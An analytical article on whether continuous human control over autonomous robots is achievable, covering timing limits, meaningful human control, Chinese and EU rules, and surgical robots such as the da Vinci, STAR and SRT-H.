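# The feasibility and cost of continuous human control over autonomous robots

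## What controlling a robot requires

Human control over an autonomous robot means that a person can direct, override or stop a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements. Several rules and ethical codes call for such control at all times and across the whole lifecycle of an AI system: design, training, testing, release, operation, updating and retirement. Taken literally, they require unconditional control, where a person can direct, override or stop the robot at any moment and in any circumstances, regardless of speed, distance or lost contact. Whether any working robot can meet that requirement depends a good deal on what counts as control, because engineers use the word for very different arrangements.

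### Ways of controlling a robot

In teleoperation, the most direct arrangement, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, and the robot does only what the person commands. In supervisory control, the robot carries out the task itself while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed both for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

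A teleoperator steers by a picture that is already old, and each correction takes effect later still, so a long delay makes it easy to overshoot and then overcorrect. Under supervisory control, the robot makes the fast corrections on board, so delay only slows the rate at which the supervisor can assign tasks and check the results. Remote assistance leaves still more to the robot. A person answers its question or suggests a course, such as going round a parked lorry, and the robot keeps control of its own motion.

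Policy writers tend to use different labels. A human is "in the loop" if the robot waits for approval before it acts, "on the loop" if the robot acts unless someone watching stops it, and "off the loop" if nobody intervenes during the action. The labels fit single decisions better than whole robots. A supervisor may be in the loop when the robot picks a destination and on the loop for every turn along the way.

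All of this is run-time control, which a person exercises while the robot is acting. People exercise design-time control beforehand, by setting the limits, goals and tests that determine what the robot may do. John McDermid, a safety engineer, makes much the same distinction in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). He argues that if people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, they can still control it by deciding whether to release it, but they then need much stronger evidence that it will behave as intended.

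What that evidence must show depends on whether stopping is harmless. Stock exchanges automatically suspend trading when a share price leaves a set range, and McDermid calls a mechanism like this an "automated off switch". Other machines have to keep working until they reach a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the robot without danger to anyone. For a driverless car, engineers call this a minimal risk condition. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a safe state slightly more widely, as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port unless it can hold its position and wait for a rescue crew. A button that halts such a machine at once therefore lets a person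 control its motion but may not let them prevent harm.

McDermid concludes that human control is always possible, but this is true only because he counts the decision to release a robot as control. Someone who wants unconditional control would not accept that, because approving a robot's release does not let anyone stop it later.

### Four conditions, and why presence meets none of them

A person can control a robot at run time only if they know what is happening and have the time, the authority and a working means to act. Putting a person in the chain does not by itself meet any of these four conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give almost the same conditions for people who review the decisions of AI systems, and add that approval becomes largely a formality when the conditions are absent.

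To control a robot, a person needs to know how it works and how to override it. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were in the cockpit when an automatic system called MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and nobody had trained the pilots to switch to manual override. McDermid adds that the person's knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. A judge who reads a computer's sentencing recommendation also has case law to go on, but an operator who sees the scene only through the robot's interpretation may end up approving its proposals without scrutiny.

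Even someone who knows everything relevant can lack time, as a passenger would if they had to decide whether to fire an airbag. A person can also lack authority, as in workplaces where, by default, nobody takes the human's actions into account. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls both this case and a malfunctioning stop button "pseudo-options", because the person only seems able to influence the system.

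The ISO/IEC specification's definition of a controllable system covers two of the four conditions, knowledge and a working means, but not time or authority. The system must be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be a human or "another external agent", so a robot commanded by a second computer could qualify. The specification uses the term "out of control state" for when a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, and the first cause it lists is an interruption of communication.

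Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an overseer, though even meeting all four doesn't guarantee much. The first is causal power, which includes both authority and a working means of using it. The second is epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The other two concern the person. One is self-control, which someone watching a fleet of uneventful vehicles may lose through boredom. The other is fitting intentions, because an overseer who doesn't want to prevent the harm won't act to prevent it.

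Their argument is conceptual, and the experimental support for it is weaker. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. This result concerns how people felt about their part in the crash, but it does suggest that people notice when their role is only nominal.

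### The timing condition

Of the four conditions, time is the easiest to put into numbers. A person can prevent a harm at run time only if

delay to the operator + human decision time + delay back + machine response time < time until harm.

Suppose a car with a remote operator is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to decide, and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to return, the car travels about 28 metres in the 2 seconds before the command arrives. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road, it then needs roughly another 14 metres to stop.

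The operator's decision accounts for 21 of the 28 metres, and the delay in the radio link accounts for the other 7. A better network could therefore save at most 7 metres at this range, though it could save more where the delay is longer.

The operator can always stop the car in time if it goes slowly enough. If a hazard appears 20 metres ahead, with the same 2-second loop and the same brakes, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 28 km/h or less. A car that detects the hazard itself and starts to brake after 0.2 seconds could be doing about 55 km/h. These figures are illustrative and assume that the on-board system sees the hazard correctly, which is a large assumption. In this example, keeping a human in charge of the stop roughly halves the car's maximum speed. ISO and IEC use the term "cost of control" for the time, space, energy and other resources that someone spends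 in exercising control, along with its side effects.

Engineers can also satisfy the inequality by shortening the delay or by using better sensors to give the operator earlier warning. Moving the emergency stop on board is usually the cheapest fix, but then the person no longer commands the stop and has only design-time control over it.

Control "at any moment" is harder to guarantee than control on average. A link that usually takes 0.25 seconds but freezes for 3 seconds once an hour has a low average delay, yet the operator cannot control the robot during the freeze. Anyone who claims unconditional control has to show that the inequality holds for the slowest message and the slowest decision, which is much harder than showing that control usually works.

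### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers have proposed a standard, "meaningful human control", that does not require anyone to win this race. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. The account that later researchers have built on most is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which sets out two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

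Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A system can get good results without tracking if it responds to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies. Someone then worked out that it was relying on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

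Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. The same person must meet both requirements. If a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but assume that its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, the condition fails because no one person has enough of the required understanding.

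This standard is weaker than unconditional control, mainly because it does not require anyone to be able to intervene at the time. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and the operator's wishes may have little influence. A driverless car with no steering wheel and no remote operator could in principle qualify. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the road. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane keeps it under meaningful human control without giving anyone a way to stop it.

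Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that humans can keep control without an operator at the moment of attack, provided that commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be direct or close in time, but they doubt that commanders following today's procedures would understand autonomous weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

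In one respect their standard is stricter than unconditional control. If a person holds a working stop button for a machine that nobody properly understands, the tracing condition fails. The standard's weakness is that it is hard to measure. The two philosophers let context determine whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it. They also concede that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

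Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the idea usable for engineers. They propose, among other things, that a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. The timing condition directly affects that ability. In the example above, it would be unfair to hold the remote operator responsible for a collision 1.5 seconds after the hazard appeared, because no command could have reached the car before 2 seconds had passed.

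### Whether autonomy costs control

If every gain in autonomy reduces human control, then requiring unconditional control limits how autonomous a robot can be. The best-known version of this view is the list of ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's report. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

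In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a more detailed account by separating four stages that can be automated to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A robot might, for example, map a building without help but still wait for permission to enter it. The three researchers also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it.

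Shneiderman thinks the single scale has misled designers into believing that more automation must mean less human control. He replaces it with two axes, one for human control and one for automation, and argues that a good design can score high on both, as lifts and cameras do. He allows exceptions. Anti-lock brakes and pacemakers need high automation and low human control because they must act too fast for anyone to step in. Playing the piano calls for the reverse, since it is worth doing largely because a human does it. He also identifies a region of excessive human control, where people are free to make deadly mistakes. Automatic systems that stop a train driver from speeding round a curve reduce human control on purpose, and unconditional control, taken literally, would let the driver override them.

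This dispute is partly about which parts of a machine's operation to count. A lift passenger chooses the floor but does not control the motor. Scoring only the motor gives high automation and little human control, while scoring the whole ride gives high levels of both. Unconditional control extends to every movement the machine makes, so the older scale fits it better. Shneiderman's examples also somewhat favour his case, since lifts run in a shaft and a bad photograph hurts nobody. He observes that people who use such devices consider themselves in control, but this does not show that they could prevent a harm.

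Better studies would measure how often people intervene in time to change the outcome. The trade-off view would be better supported if automating more of a fixed task made interventions come later or fail more often, regardless of how designers changed the displays and training. Shneiderman's view would be better supported if a redesign automated more of the task without lowering the rate of successful interventions, especially on a task with real hazards and only a few seconds to intervene.

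Existing research does not settle whether a robot can have high autonomy while a person keeps a working override. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed with him that models like the ten levels of automation may describe operators in complex systems poorly. They also agreed that the field should move from constrained, artificial experiments towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face. Their agreement counts against using the ten levels to predict what happens to the human, but it does not yet show that a person can keep a working override over a highly autonomous robot.

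## A code that demands control at all times

China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence contain one of the clearest official demands for constant human control. A national committee on AI governance issued the norms on 25 September 2021 for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. They do not mention robots, but they apply to robots that run on AI.

### The controllability clause

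One sentence of Article 3 gives humans full power to make their own decisions, along with the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. It also requires everyone concerned to ensure that AI is always under human control. The clause makes no exception for speed, distance or a broken radio link, so as written it requires unconditional control.

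The code has two English versions, which describe the required control differently. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "human control". The third-party translation in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), part of an online collection of AI policy documents, uses "meaningful human control". The Chinese original, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) from 科技部 (the Ministry of Science and Technology), reads 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", and has no word for "meaningful". The government's later wording in AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), "always under the control of humans", also omits "meaningful".

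The extra word matters because meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, does not require anyone to be able to intervene at the time. A manufacturer could cite the AGORA wording to argue that a well-understood robot remains under control while it is out of contact. The Chinese wording gives that argument much less support. The adjective makes only a limited difference, though, because both translations keep a separate right to halt the system at any time, and a robot that is out of contact does not meet that requirement in either translation.

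The translators also disagree about the halt itself, which CSET translates as "terminate" and AGORA as "suspend". "Suspend" is closer, because the Chinese verb, 中止, normally means to break something off partway, while 终止 means to end it for good. For an engineer, suspending a robot means pausing it so that it can resume, with its position, load and unfinished task still in memory. Terminating its operation could mean simply cutting the power.

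### Eighteen duties and no penalty

The rest of the code divides the work of control among four groups. Articles 5 to 9 cover management, including writing policy and standards, and require risk monitoring and early warning. Articles 10 to 13 cover research and development. Articles 14 to 17 require suppliers to give users an easy way to leave the "AI mode", to have an emergency plan, and to be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system lawfully. Under Articles 18 to 22, users are supposed to learn how to operate and maintain the product and what to do in an emergency.

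The duties on developers fit awkwardly with the controllability clause. Article 12 requires them to improve controllability and to make AI verifiable, supervisable and predictable "gradually". If AI must always be under human control, it is hard to see how developers can be allowed to make it supervisable only gradually. Perhaps the drafters meant Article 3 as a goal and Article 12 as the route to it, which would make "always" weaker than it sounds.

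CSET notes that the document neither specifies how to enforce the norms nor mentions punishments. Article 23 leaves interpretation to the committee that issued them, and Article 24 invites ministries, companies and universities to write more detailed rules. One such set, 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), from Chongqing's science bureau, lists the Norms among its legal and policy bases and requires ethics review for the same four kinds of AI activity. At national level, the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* requires organisations that create AI systems to set up or hire an ethics review committee. A final trial version followed in April 2026. Under Article 15 of the draft, reviewers examine whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, along with four other matters, according to 新民晚报's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a Shanghai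 newspaper article. A research team can therefore face questions about controllability before a project goes ahead, although nobody can fine it under the Norms.

### From the clause to a machine

Consider a wheeled robot that carries medicines through a hospital. The hospital owns it, a contractor's staff watch it from another city, and its manufacturer sends it software updates. Patients and visitors share the corridors with it.

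A workable requirement for full decision-making power would list the decisions that the robot may not take alone, such as entering a patient's room or handing over a controlled drug, and make it wait for a person's answer before each one. A person could not approve every decision the robot makes. If it revises its path ten times a second, it makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour shift, and approving them at 1.5 seconds each would take 120 hours.

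Respecting the right to refuse depends mostly on how the hospital runs the service. A patient who doesn't want the robot needs a nurse who can bring the medicine, and the code requires suitable alternatives for vulnerable groups where necessary. Refusal is harder for a visitor who never asked for a service but meets the robot in a corridor. The hospital may be able to respect that refusal only by keeping the robot out of some corridors.

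To let people withdraw at any time, the robot has to release whatever it is holding, back off and stay back. It also has to respond to people without an account, app or training, so the signal must be something like a push or a large button. If "AI mode" has an opposite, it is presumably a manual mode in which staff can release the brakes and wheel the robot away.

Suspension needs a stop control within reach of whoever may use it, wired so that it still works if the main computer crashes. For remote staff, engineers commonly add a "heartbeat", a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. If the station sends one every 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes after 0.5 seconds without one, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres after the last message before it begins to brake. The robot stops because it has lost contact with the staff, who can't restart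 it or move it out of a doorway until the link returns. The heartbeat therefore satisfies a rule that the robot must not run unsupervised, but not a rule that it must always be under human control.

"Always" also covers times when the robot isn't delivering anything. The stop has to keep working while an update is installing, and someone has to hold the passwords if the contractor goes bankrupt. These questions are reasonable because the code's stated aim is to bring ethics into the entire life cycle.

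### Which human is meant

The controllability clause grants the power to halt a system to 人类, which means human beings or humankind. It doesn't specify which people hold that power, although the drafters referred to "users" in Article 16 and "relevant parties" in Articles 17 and 19. Giving this right to humankind is a fine principle, but applying it to a robot requires specifying whose commands the robot must obey.

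Control requires knowledge, time, authority and a working means, and none of the candidates has all four. A visitor in the corridor can see that the robot is about to run over a drip line and is close enough to act, but has no authority over the robot. The remote operator has authority and a means, but only a delayed and partial view. The manufacturer knows the machine best but has the least knowledge of what is happening in the corridor. The hospital has the strongest legal claim to decide what its robot does, but may have no one nearby at a given moment.

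Their orders can conflict. A frightened patient might press the stop button while the remote operator, who can see a bed coming down the corridor, orders the robot to move aside. Both can cite the same sentence of Article 3. Or the manufacturer might discover a brake fault and send a command to disable every robot of that model while the hospital is using one to carry urgent blood. Article 15 forbids supplying products that don't meet quality standards, which favours the manufacturer, but the human right to decide could favour the hospital.

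One person's rights can also conflict with each other. If a robot has pinned someone against a wall, it must move before that person can withdraw from the interaction. But if a helper suspends the robot's operation, the robot stays where it is.

A common-sense rule is that anyone may stop the robot but only an authorised person may restart it. This lets the patient overrule the operator, but it leaves the corridor blocked. It also lets any passer-by disable the hospital's deliveries. The rule depends on a stopped robot being harmless, which isn't true of every machine. A designer therefore has to rank people's authority for each kind of command, and the code provides no ranking.

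### What China added in 2026

Chinese authorities have since written several documents that deal with robots more directly. On 28 February 2026, the industry ministry's standards committee released a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. According to 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), its six parts cover general ground rules, computing and AI models, body parts, whole robots, their uses, and safety and ethics. The safety and ethics part applies to the whole lifecycle. Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users took part. The framework is mainly a plan for which standards to write. In August, the ministry followed it with a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating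 at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

In May the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the committee presents it as a principle-based reference document, so it is not binding. The guideline keeps the idea that humans lead, but it calls for human control, emergency response and intervention "at key stages", which is much narrower than "always".

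On 30 November the science ministry published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots that combine an absolute and a graded approach. Their key requirement is that robots always be under effective human supervision, authorisation and control that can halt them, according to the Xinhua reporter 温 (2026) in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*. The guidelines also make a robot's degree of autonomy an important basis for grading its risk and setting the intensity of human supervision, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. Developers of robots that go on learning must mark the boundary between the robot's decisions and the supervisor's, and fix the points at which a human has to confirm. They must also build a way to transfer control between robot and person, so that someone can pause, adjust or terminate the system "when necessary". Constant supervision of varying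 intensity is easier to build than what was demanded in 2021, though developers still have to work out who the supervisor is.

Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. Both the Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, and the state broadcaster's version, carried in IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, give one requirement as 情感模式一键关闭功能, a one-touch function for turning off the *emotional mode*. Global Times (2026) translates it the same way. HeadTopics' *China Drafts Rules to Restrict Human-Robot Intimacy and Emotional Dependency*, from a news aggregator, instead describes a "one-click deactivation function" that gives users immediate control over the device, which sounds like an off switch for the whole robot. Under the Chinese wording, a robot helping someone out of bed would stop acting as an affectionate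 companion when the function was used, but could go on lifting.

The proposal does require human approval before one kind of movement, intimate physical contact, which the user must actively confirm. It also assigns responsibilities to developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, and gives each robot a tamper-proof identifier. These measures should make it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible for what. An emergency stop would fit better in the separate electrical and mechanical safety standards that the ministry proposed at the same time.

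None of this is law yet. From 3 to 9 December, the ministry invited comment on a plan to write the standard. The plan allows 18 months for drafting, and manufacturers such as UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

### Two European rules with conditions attached

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe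 state. The Chinese clause does not specify a safe state.

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

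Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, fits the hospital robot more closely. It applies from 20 January 2027 and has a category for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can maintain their essential safety functions in their working area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. The supervisor can use it to control the machine only by stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are available only if the supervisor can see the area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working.

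So the supervisor has very few powers, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function that provides them is active. For machines whose behaviour keeps developing after they leave the factory, the regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct them in order to keep them safe. European law therefore also contains absolute requirements, which apply to particular functions of the machine.

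The European texts also come closer to specifying which human is meant. The Machinery Regulation provides for a designated supervisor. Under the AI Act, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both schemes treat the visitor in the corridor only as someone the robot should avoid hitting.

### Absolute or graded wording

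The best argument for an absolute wording is that the company that wants to sell the robot will often be the one applying a graded one. A manufacturer deciding how much oversight is proportionate has a reason to find the risk low. It also has to decide early, when nobody has much experience of how the machine fails. A rule that a person must always be able to stop the robot leaves less to argue about, and it gets the stop circuit into the first design, when it is cheap to include. Lawyers can add exceptions later if the rule proves too strict, but a company that has sold thousands of robots without a stop will resist adding one.

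However, people tend to interpret a rule more loosely when no one can meet it. The hospital could employ one person to watch video from forty robots and record that all forty are under human control, even though that person could intervene in time with only one or two. Sterz and colleagues' term "pseudo-options" describes this situation well. An absolute rule without penalties encourages this practice, because nobody has to test whether the watcher could have done anything.

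Human attention is also limited. Global Times reports that China expected to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If each worked a forty-hour week with its own supervisor, one year's output would need 100,000 full-time supervisors, or about 420,000 if the robots ran round the clock. Most of those supervisors would spend most of their time watching robots that needed no intervention. A graded rule lets an employer assign them to robots that are heavy, fast or close to children.

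The argument for absolute wording is strongest for the ability to stop a robot, which costs little once a designer has built it in, while the argument for grading is strongest for human attention, which costs wages every hour. A sensible rule could be strict about the ability and flexible about the attention. The science ministry's November guidelines and the Machinery Regulation both lean toward this approach, but the 2021 clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

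Even this compromise doesn't solve the problem of lost contact. If the remote supervisor must always be able to stop the robot, the robot must stay within signal range and halt whenever the signal drops out. In a hospital, that means a few stalled deliveries and some extra wireless equipment, but the same rule would prohibit any job beyond reliable radio contact.

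## Surgical robots under the surgeon's hands

In most robotic surgery, a person already controls every movement of the instruments, usually from a few metres away, so distance and lost connections hardly matter. The best-known system is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*).

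### How the da Vinci follows a hand

The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient, and holds a pair of handles. Sensors track the handles, and a computer turns their movements into commands for the arms at the operating table. These arms hold instruments that enter the body through small cuts, and the instruments move only when the surgeon's hands do.

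The computer scales down the surgeon's hand movements, so that with a ratio of three to one, moving a hand 3 centimetres moves the instrument 1 centimetre. It also filters out tremor. A hand typically trembles around ten times a second, much faster than a surgeon makes deliberate movements, so the filter can remove the fast part of the signal and keep the rest. The filter would also remove a deliberate flick of the same speed, because it responds only to frequency.

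The robot also limits how the instruments can move. Sliding an instrument sideways where it passes through the body wall would stretch or tear the wall, so the arm pivots around that point. The arms stop at the end of their joints' range, and the instruments lock if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. The designers set these limits long before the operation, which makes them design-time control.

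Within those limits, the surgeon has the knowledge, time, authority and means to control the robot, although older models give no sense of touch. Stopping is the weak point, because freezing the instruments doesn't stop a patient from bleeding. The team therefore also needs to be able to remove the robot and finish the operation by hand.

### Moving the surgeon further away

The da Vinci's developers first conceived it as a way to operate on wounded soldiers from a distance, according to *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*. Distance adds latency, but teleoperators start to overshoot only with longer delays. With a short delay, a surgeon still reaches the target in the normal time, according to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*.

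In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different levels of surgical experience did four tasks with a surgical robot at delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They took significantly longer at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. Times were about the same at 70 and 100 milliseconds, then rose as the delay grew, and the distance the forceps travelled followed a similar pattern. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, people with robotic experience did at least as well as the less experienced groups did with no delay. That is a lenient comparison, since a patient would presumably want to know how the same surgeon would have done without the delay.

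Older experiments produced much looser limits on delay. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes one in which a surgeon in Baltimore performed tasks in Singapore and found delays below 700 milliseconds acceptable. In another, between two Canadian cities, delay had a pronounced effect only when the round trip exceeded 400 milliseconds, and the researchers put the tolerable maximum at about 600. The gastrectomy study cites simulator work in which surgery was feasible below 200 milliseconds and people failed to complete tasks beyond 800.

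These thresholds differ partly because they measure different things. People slow down at 70 milliseconds, but they can still finish a task at several times that delay. Surgeons' own ratings start to drop somewhere in between. When eight advisers and eight trainees operated on pigs with up to 200 milliseconds of simulated delay, *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* found no significant difference in operating times, but the advisers tended to give lower ratings from 150 milliseconds. Whether such thresholds are safe for patients is still disputed. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a medical journal, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether current clinical claims are over-optimistic.

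Surgeons can compensate for delay by slowing down, though this is less useful when an artery is bleeding. An instrument moving at 110 millimetres per second, about the fastest speed in Yee and colleagues' recordings of surgeons, travels 11 millimetres during a 100-millisecond delay. At 5 millimetres per second, it travels half a millimetre. This is the timing condition on a small scale, and it helps explain why delay makes a task slower before making it impossible.

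Surgeons have operated on patients across oceans. In 2001 a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, and in June 2025 a surgeon in Orlando removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. Surgeons in the gastrectomy study completed its standardised tasks on live pigs over wired international networks with delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds.

A broken connection is a bigger problem than a slow one. The obvious safeguard is a second surgeon at the bedside who can take over if the link fails, which keeps the patient under human control. But the main reason for operating remotely is that the patient's hospital lacks the right surgeon, so requiring a capable one at the bedside reduces the benefit somewhat.

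### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgeons can also hand over some of the movement to the robot without leaving the room. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 (86%) at Level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control. Four (8%) were at Level 2, where the robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and three (6%) were at Level 3, where it generates a plan for the individual patient and the surgeon decides whether to use it. None reached Level 4, where a robot makes medical decisions under supervision, or Level 5, where it needs no human.

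TSolution One, a Level 3 robot, mills bone for joint replacements while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. Bone is a good starting point for automation because it keeps its shape, so a plan based on an earlier scan still fits, whereas soft tissue shifts and stretches during the operation.

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, all cleared systems need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That seems to describe TSolution One only if watching the robot counts as control.

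Sources differ in how they assign the levels. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) puts the da Vinci at 0, the lowest level on its scale, while Lee and colleagues count such systems as Level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. A technical report described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* avoids some of this inconsistency by identifying who generates, selects, executes and monitors each option, which gives more information about human control than a single number does. Under that scheme, TSolution One generates and executes the plan, while the surgeon selects and monitors.

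Lee and colleagues' count is almost three years old and covers models of robot, not operations, but the general picture has not changed. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) says that autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

### STAR: more even stitches, more slowly

Saeidi and colleagues tested whether a robot could join two ends of bowel under supervision. Their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had one arm with a suturing tool and another with a camera that tracked markers on the tissue. STAR waited for a pause in the breathing cycle, mapped the bowel and proposed stitching plans. The operator chose one, and if the tissue then moved more than 3 millimetres, STAR alerted the operator to start a new plan. The operator also corrected missed stitches.

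The main comparison used artificial bowel on a stage that imitated breathing. Four surgeons sutured it with a da Vinci robot and with ordinary hand-held instruments.

| | STAR | da Vinci | Hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels sutured | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average time (minutes) | 55.4 | 32.0 | 51.1 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |

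The last row gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average spacing. STAR's stitches were clearly more evenly spaced, and it needed fewer second attempts. It was also slower than the table suggests, because the surgeons put their stitches closer together. STAR averaged about 2.3 minutes per stitch, compared with 0.9 for the da Vinci.

Saeidi and colleagues attribute 19.7 minutes per bowel to replanning and supervision that the da Vinci didn't need. That is most of the 23.4-minute gap, so STAR's slow arm movements accounted for a fairly small part of the extra time.

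They then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon sutured a fifth by hand as a control. For safety, they gave the operator more tasks than in the artificial bowel tests, including approving each firing of the needle. STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, down from 83% in artificial bowel, and the operator had to adjust the other 29 of 86. The surgeon placed only 57% correctly at the first attempt but was faster, taking 25.6 minutes compared with STAR's average of 62.

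A week later the researchers tested the healed joins for leaks at pressures up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The control and two of STAR's four joins held at that pressure, while STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. The tissue had healed similarly in all five animals, and Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on measures including leaks. The comparison seems too small to support that conclusion, and the two failures at low pressure count against it.

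### SRT-H: a robot that takes instructions in words

STAR depended on markers and hand-written planning rules. A later Johns Hopkins system, SRT-H, learned to control a da Vinci robot from recordings of people operating one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders they tested, without human intervention. The gallbladders were not in living animals, and the system performed only one stage of the operation, placing clips on the bile duct and the artery and cutting between them. The robot paused for people to load the clips and swap the tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

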